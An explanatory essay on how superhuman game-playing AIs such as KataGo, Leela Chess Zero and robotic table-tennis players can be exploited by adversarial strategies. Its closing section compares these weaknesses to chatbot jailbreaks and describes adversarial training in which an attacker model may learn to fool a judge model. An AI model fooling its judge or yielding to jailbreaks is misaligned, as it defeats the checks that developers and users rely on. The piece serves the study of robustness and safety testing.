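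Skilled players found that the robot struggled with underspin, backward spin that keeps the ball low after it bounces. It returned about half of the balls with some underspin and almost none with a lot of it, but 60% of balls with strong topspin. Players who mentioned underspin after the second or third game were more likely to have won their match. They were also better players, so using underspin may not explain all of their success.

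The robot's design prevented it from correcting this weakness. A hard-coded limit kept the paddle from getting too close to the table, so no skill could reach some of the lowest balls, whatever the preferences were. The preferences also played no part in returning serves, where the robot used a classifier to choose between its topspin and underspin skills. In earlier tests, that classifier had recognised only 40% of underspin serves. A player could therefore serve with underspin all match without making the robot any more likely to treat the next serve as underspin.

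It is less certain whether the adaptation helped in other ways. Against beginners and intermediate players, the robot won every first game, did worse in the second and improved in the third. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that the humans needed a game to get used to the robot, the better players then found its weak points, and the robot had learned their style by the third game. They may be right, but everyone played the adapting version, so there are no scores from a robot with fixed preferences for comparison.

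The preferences for several forehand skills changed by 50% or more during a match. Some of this change probably had little to do with the opponent, because the preferences also corrected for differences between the simulator and the real robot. By the end, one backhand skill had between 27% and 30% of the total preference against every group of players, from beginners to the most advanced.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues thought that further training could fill many of the gaps. They had already run seven cycles of rally training, in which they collected shots from human opponents, added them to the simulator and retrained the skills. Performance was still improving after the seventh.

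### Sony's Ace

Ace, a robot built by Sony AI, plays at a much higher level, though not a superhuman one. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, Dunham reported for Reuters in 2026. After a year of improvements, it beat seven of eight professionals at least once between February and April 2026, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). One of them, the Olympic medallist Miu Hirano, estimated that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

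Ace adjusts its swing during each shot as it tracks the ball. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* says that it also samples a different skill for each shot to make its play harder to predict. The 2026 version has nine skills, which combine three directions with three kinds of spin. This variety makes a weakness harder to find, as does Ace's lack of any visible reaction. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to Ace, said in comments supplied by Sony AI and quoted by Dunham that it was impossible to sense which shots the robot disliked. But the variety is random, and neither page describes Ace adapting to a particular opponent by changing how often it uses each skill.

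Rui Takenaka, an elite player who had faced Ace before, found that a simple serve worked better than a complicated one. Ace returned complicated spin with complicated spin, but it returned a "knuckle" serve, which has very little spin, with a simpler ball that Takenaka could attack. It is unclear how often this succeeded or whether weaker players could do it, so it may be a good tactic against Ace rather than a weakness in the strict sense. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Reuters that professionals are very good at adapting and finding weaknesses, "which is an area that we are working on".

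Ace improved between 2025 and 2026 mostly because its makers retrained it on shots from earlier matches, enlarged its network, improved the simulator and fitted stronger motors. The professionals were also new to Ace, except for one who played it again three weeks later. Ace won 75% of its matches against her on the first date and all of them on the second. This is weak evidence that she had not found a weakness she could reliably exploit, but Sony AI does not report whether the robot changed between the two dates.

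### Would memory stop repeated exploitation?

The experiments tested different parts of the claim:

| System | Noticing | A better reply | Relevant training | Level of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSumo agents | Tested with improving opponents | Often found by meta-learning | Yes, but memory was reset between opponent versions | Not compared with humans |
| Suphx | Not tested | Not tested | None for opponents' habits | Above most top humans, without run-time adjustment |
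| StratFormer | Tested with habits in poker | Found in a six-card game | Yes, for exploiting others | Toy game |
| DeepMind's robot | After each rally shot | None for some low balls | Hand-written update rule | Amateur |
| Ace | Not tested | Not tested during a match | No reported training to adapt to a player | Professional |

Detecting that an opponent has found a weakness may be the easiest part of adapting for a superhuman agent, because it so rarely loses. Suppose one opponent in 1,000 knows a trick that wins 90% of games, while everybody else wins 1%. Each loss multiplies the odds that the opponent knows the trick by 90. The probability is about 8% after one loss and 89% after two in a row. An agent that remembered results could therefore have identified Pelrine as a likely exploiter by the third game. Detecting the trick during a game would be much harder, since KataGo often predicted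 a win until just before it lost the ring.

Finding a better reply is more difficult. The agent cannot tell from a loss alone which move was wrong, and KataGo's network would still rate the next ring as safe. But the agent might not need to understand rings if it played more cautiously against this opponent, capturing small enclosed groups early and defending its own stones even when that seemed unnecessary. An early KataGo network sometimes survived the attack because it made defensive moves of this kind. These moves waste points, but a superhuman program can give up many points and still beat an amateur.

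Ordinary self-play would not teach an agent to make that switch. Developers could train it in matches of several games, against a pool that mixed normal players with attackers like those Tseng and colleagues produced. They would let the agent keep its memory throughout each match and reward it for its total score. To test the result, they could hold back some attackers from training and count how many games each one won before the agent stopped losing to it. They would also need to test the same agent with its memory cleared after every game. If it did equally well that way, the improvement would be due to the extra training rather than the memory.

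## What these weaknesses imply about unfamiliar play

The researchers who attacked KataGo drew a conclusion that goes well beyond Go. Their summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), describes a common assumption that AI systems will stop failing on misleading inputs once they become capable enough. KataGo was a good test of this assumption because it was already stronger than any human in ordinary games. The argument runs as follows:

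1. Go programs play far better than humans in ordinary games.
2. They trained against an opponent that was trying to beat them, which should have removed most weaknesses.
3. Attackers trained with much less computation still beat them, even after developers have retrained them.
4. High average ability therefore doesn't ensure good play in the worst case, and systems that trained under less favourable conditions probably have similar weaknesses.

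Tseng and colleagues give two more reasons why Go should be a favourable case. First, an attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change any part of a picture. Second, playing well and being hard to exploit don't conflict in principle, because a perfect player would do both. They may conflict in practice for a network of limited size, since the KataGo defender that trained for nine rounds against attackers became weaker in normal games.

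The argument is strong for KataGo, but applying it to other systems is a prediction, and how much confidence that deserves depends on how closely they resemble a Go program.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that KataGo was not superhuman because strong human players could beat it. One commenter objected that a human had only carried out a strategy that a computer had found using roughly a tenth of the computation that went into KataGo.

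The writer compared this to preparing for a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If a computer found a flaw in one of Carlsen's favourite openings and a player used it to win, most people would credit the player. The commenter thought the case would be less clear if the player had first run millions of practice games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen. The writer replied that no human could memorise all the resulting lines, so the player would have to learn a general idea and apply it at the board, as chess players normally do.

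The human wins count, but they don't show that the winner is better at Go. Much of the disagreement is about whether a program has to do more than play better Go than people to be called "superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the attacks, said his team had started using "typically superhuman". In 2026, Nate Morse still described KataGo as "100% superhuman" when he and Lantz discussed Shin Jin-seo's match in *Go Lives*.

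Wu's version is the most useful, although an average depends on who the opponents are. Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents 99% of the time and those who know a certain trick 10% of the time. If one opponent in 100 knows the trick, the program wins 98% of its games. If half of them know it, the same program wins 54.5%.

The argument depends only on the claim about ordinary games, which is well established. A commenter on the same article cites an estimate by Wang and colleagues that KataGo with 512 visits per move was at least 500 Elo points above the top-ranked human. A player with that advantage should win about 95% of games.

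### Whether self-play supplies the right adversary

Self-play resembles adversarial training, which partly protects image classifiers against misleading pictures. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed easily discovered weaknesses, because an agent that finds a simple trick will use it against itself until it learns to counter it.

That works only if one side rates the trick as promising. Suppose KataGo's network wrongly gives the owner of a ring a 99% chance of winning. In self-play, the other side evaluates the position with the same network, gives an attack on the ring little chance, and usually plays elsewhere, so neither side learns that the attack would have worked. Wang and colleagues' attacker had a separate network, which could learn from its results that KataGo's estimate was wrong.

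In self-play, an agent's opponent plays to win but misjudges the same situations as the agent does. AlphaStar's exploiters were closer to the kind of opponent needed to expose those errors, because they trained specifically to beat the main agents.

But the misconception may not come from self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks only on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other, their ResTNet, mixed convolutional and transformer layers. They then had the cyclic attacker play 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet.

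A network trained only on human games can therefore misjudge rings, probably because those games contain so few of them. Wu wrote in the discussion of the "superhuman" article that a notable large ring appears in top professional play only once every few years, and is usually news when it does. This suggests that self-play's main fault was not supplying the missing examples.

If KataGo counts some liberties twice, as Wu suggests, that would explain why the missing examples matter. To avoid double counting, the network would have to record which points it had already counted. Counting without that record takes less memory and gives the right answer for nearly every group in ordinary games. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code that works on a branching structure but never stops counting on one that contains a loop.

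Nobody has confirmed that KataGo counts this way, but the same problem could arise in any system whose training data contain almost no examples that distinguish a correct rule from an easier one.

### How cheap the attacks are

The attacks on KataGo took much less computation than training KataGo, but they still took a large effort. The original attacking program could query KataGo's network at any time, and it played about a million games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. A human playing ten one-hour games a day would need about 270 years to play that many.

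An opponent without these advantages would have much more difficulty. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their work. Humans can find simpler weaknesses without a computer, as players did with the crouching trick and the early Dota 2 bot, but the ring attack seems to have been too long and unnatural to discover by chance.

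Once someone had found the attack, however, others could copy it with very little effort, as Kellin Pelrine did by studying game records. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop an attack on a public program and then use it against a private one. Limiting how many games a user can play would make a new attack harder to find but would not stop someone who already knew one.

Repairs have worked better for some other weaknesses. One of the researchers mentioned two, the flying knife and ladders, in the discussion of the "superhuman" article. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a chain and the other extends it by a stone each time, so the chase runs diagonally across the board. Whether the chain escapes can depend on a single stone on the far side. Many Go programs used to misjudge ladders, but developers have since added countermeasures, and neither weakness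 is now a reliable way to beat the best programs.

KataGo handles ladders with an extra input that marks the stones a ladder would capture. Ordinary code can calculate this because the moves in a ladder are mostly forced. Whether a large ring of stones will survive is harder to calculate, which may be why KataGo's developers relied on examples for that.

A different network design can also help with ladders. Ju and colleagues kept their two trained networks unchanged and added a small output to each that learned to predict whether a chain would escape. The predictions were right in 59% of test positions with the convolutional network and 80% with ResTNet.

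### Meaningless stones

The cyclic attack could exploit a weakness specific to rings of stones, so it matters whether Go programs also fail in other unfamiliar positions. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for positions in which one or two pointless stones made a program blunder. They took positions from real games and added stones inside territory that was already settled. They used KataGo, searching 800 positions per move and given the original best move as a hint, to check that the new stones made no real difference to either side's chances.

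The researchers counted two kinds of failure. In one, the program's estimate of its winning chances was wrong by at least 50 percentage points. In the other, its chosen move reduced its chances by at least that much. The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which they found at least one such failure by KataGo after adding up to two stones:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Wrong estimate | Losing move |
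|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These figures make the failures look more common than they are. When KataGo searched 50 positions per move, the researchers had it evaluate an average of more than 75,000 altered positions per game, and one failure among them was enough for the game to count. KataGo may also not have been superhuman at this setting. Lan and colleagues thought it was, but Wang and colleagues put the threshold for a KataGo network of that period at about 128 positions per move.

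Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They agreed that the added stones were meaningless in all of them, quickly in 90% of cases and after more thought in the rest. Once they knew the correct move, they could always see that KataGo's move was wrong when it had played without search, but only 70% of the time when it had searched.

Wang and colleagues raised a more serious objection. KataGo's network receives the last few moves as well as the board, so its input showed that it had just played a pointless stone itself. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could just make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no way to steer a real game into these positions, so the mistakes they found are not weaknesses in the strict sense.

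The experiment is better evidence on whether stronger programs are more robust. KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both searched 800 positions. When the researchers required an error of at least 70 points, they could mislead KataGo's value output in 94% of games and Leela Zero's in 84%. They could mislead KataGo's choice of move in 82% of games and Leela Zero's in 93%, so the stronger program was more robust only in choosing moves.

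The order of recent moves had a surprisingly large effect. Averaging KataGo's move probabilities over two versions of the position, each with a different move listed as the latest, reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58% of games. This takes little computation, but two-stone attacks still succeeded in 89% of games.

### Inconsistent evaluations in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in chess programs by comparing positions that must have the same value, which they could do without knowing the correct value. For example, swapping the colours and reflecting the board should not change the value for the player to move. Playing the only legal move should not change the value for the player who makes it. If a program gives two such positions very different values, at least one of the values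 must be wrong.

In tests at a superhuman setting of 400 positions searched per move, Leela Chess Zero was nearly always consistent when the players swapped sides. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to +1, in about 0.01% of 400,000 positions from real games.

The results were worse for unusual positions. The researchers placed a few pieces at random on a board without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. In about 180 of 200,000 such positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5. A search for the largest inconsistencies found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

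Some mistakes also occurred in positions from real games. In one, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only three to seven.

Stockfish failed the same kinds of check, both with a neural network and with an older evaluation function that experts wrote by hand, so such mistakes are not limited to Go, neural networks or self-play. But a rare mistake in one position does much less damage than a plan that wins most games. The evidence for exploitable weaknesses in superhuman programs is much stronger in Go than in chess, where Timbers and colleagues' attacker found none in the later versions of their own program.

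### Nim

Some simple games are hard for self-play in a different way. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows from a short calculation. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, a player wins by always leaving an even number of ones in every column.

With heaps of 1, 3 and 5 counters, or 001, 011 and 101 in binary, the columns contain one, one and three 1s, all odd numbers. Reducing the heap of 5 to 2, or 010, changes these counts to zero, two and two, all even, so the opponent is now losing.

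Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim. The agent became proficient only with fewer than ten heaps, although they argue that a player who understands the game well enough should manage 50 or more. On larger boards its value output was no better than guessing. Changing the training settings made little difference.

If one heap in Nim is hidden, the others give no indication of who is winning, whereas seeing most of a Go or chess board usually allows a reasonable guess. A network that improves by picking up partial clues therefore has none to start from. Its poor evaluations also make the search less useful, which gives the network worse moves to learn from.

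Riis said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* that such agents can become competitive while "missing optimal moves across many positions". This supports the claim that winning games does not prove an agent has learned the underlying principle. It is weaker evidence about superhuman agents, because anyone who knows Nim's rule could beat the Nim agent on a large board. The cause also differs from the suspected cause of KataGo's weakness. More examples of rings improved KataGo's judgement of them, whereas Nim's rule is hard to learn even from common positions.

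### A fair comparison with humans

Humans have blind spots too, but they seem to recover from them more easily. The best evidence comes from the ring attack. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can stop it almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring. Humans see very few large rings, so they must be applying what they learned from ordinary captures.

Some of this robustness is accidental. Tseng and colleagues mention that beginners often rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but happens to stop the attack. As these players improve, they drop the habit and may become easier to trap for a while.

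There is less evidence that humans can correct a blind spot after a single loss. Kasparov in 1996 and Shin Jin-seo in 2026 both recovered after losing the first game of a match, whereas the KataGo bot kept losing to Pelrine's plan. But neither man had lost to a repeatable trick, so their recoveries show that humans can change plans quickly, not that they can always find and repair a misjudgement. Humans can also be slow to find an answer, as when the grandmaster needed nearly forty fast games to beat Leela playing without a knight.

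Researchers have also searched much harder for weaknesses in programs than in human players. Nobody can copy a grandmaster, stop the copy from learning and play a million games against it. If someone could, they might find some very strange ways to beat humans. A real grandmaster would notice the experiments and change their play, which protects them partly by making their weaknesses harder to find.

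An experiment could directly compare KataGo with amateurs who have never seen the ring attack. Each amateur would lose one game to it, then face rings of different sizes and positions on the board. The experimenters would retrain a copy of KataGo on the same single game and give it the same test. They would also need to test amateurs who had not lost to the attack, because many humans might defend correctly the first time.

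### Language models

Gleave compared KataGo's weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot give harmful answers its developers trained it to withhold. He told Scientific American in 2024 that if researchers couldn't solve the problem in a game as simple as Go, there was little prospect of fixing jailbreaks in ChatGPT soon.

Comparing Go agents to language models is reasonable in some ways, since users can try many prompts on the same model, and a prompt that works can spread to people who could not have found it themselves. Language models also lack some of the advantages Go agents have. They accept almost any text, and a model that refuses more requests to be safe becomes less useful.

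However, chatbot developers have defences that a Go program does not. They can monitor conversations, block users and have a second model check the answers, so a jailbreak that works on a model may still fail against the whole service. KataGo's record is a good reason to test language models with new attacks after every repair, but we can't use it to predict how often those attacks will succeed.

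A small experiment by Fluri and colleagues shows how a narrow fix can fail to carry over to related errors. They asked GPT-4, a much weaker model than the best ones of 2026, to forecast events. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite were seriously inconsistent in 10.9% of cases. Telling GPT-4 to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That increase is only about five questions out of 104 and could be chance, but there was no sign that the improvement had spread. The researchers changed only the prompt, and further training might have had a broader effect.

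Developers can also train two language models against each other, one to write attacks and the other to resist them. This is similar to the nine rounds of training that Tseng and colleagues tried with KataGo. The rules of Go determine who won each game, but a person or a program has to judge whether a language model's answer was harmful. If the judge is another model, the attacker may learn to fool the judge instead of the defender.

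The final defender in the Go experiment still lost to newly trained attackers, which suggests that a language model's success against its training partner would be weak evidence of safety. Developers would need to test the model against attackers that had played no part in its training. They would also need to test it on ordinary requests, because a model that refused everything would withstand every attack.
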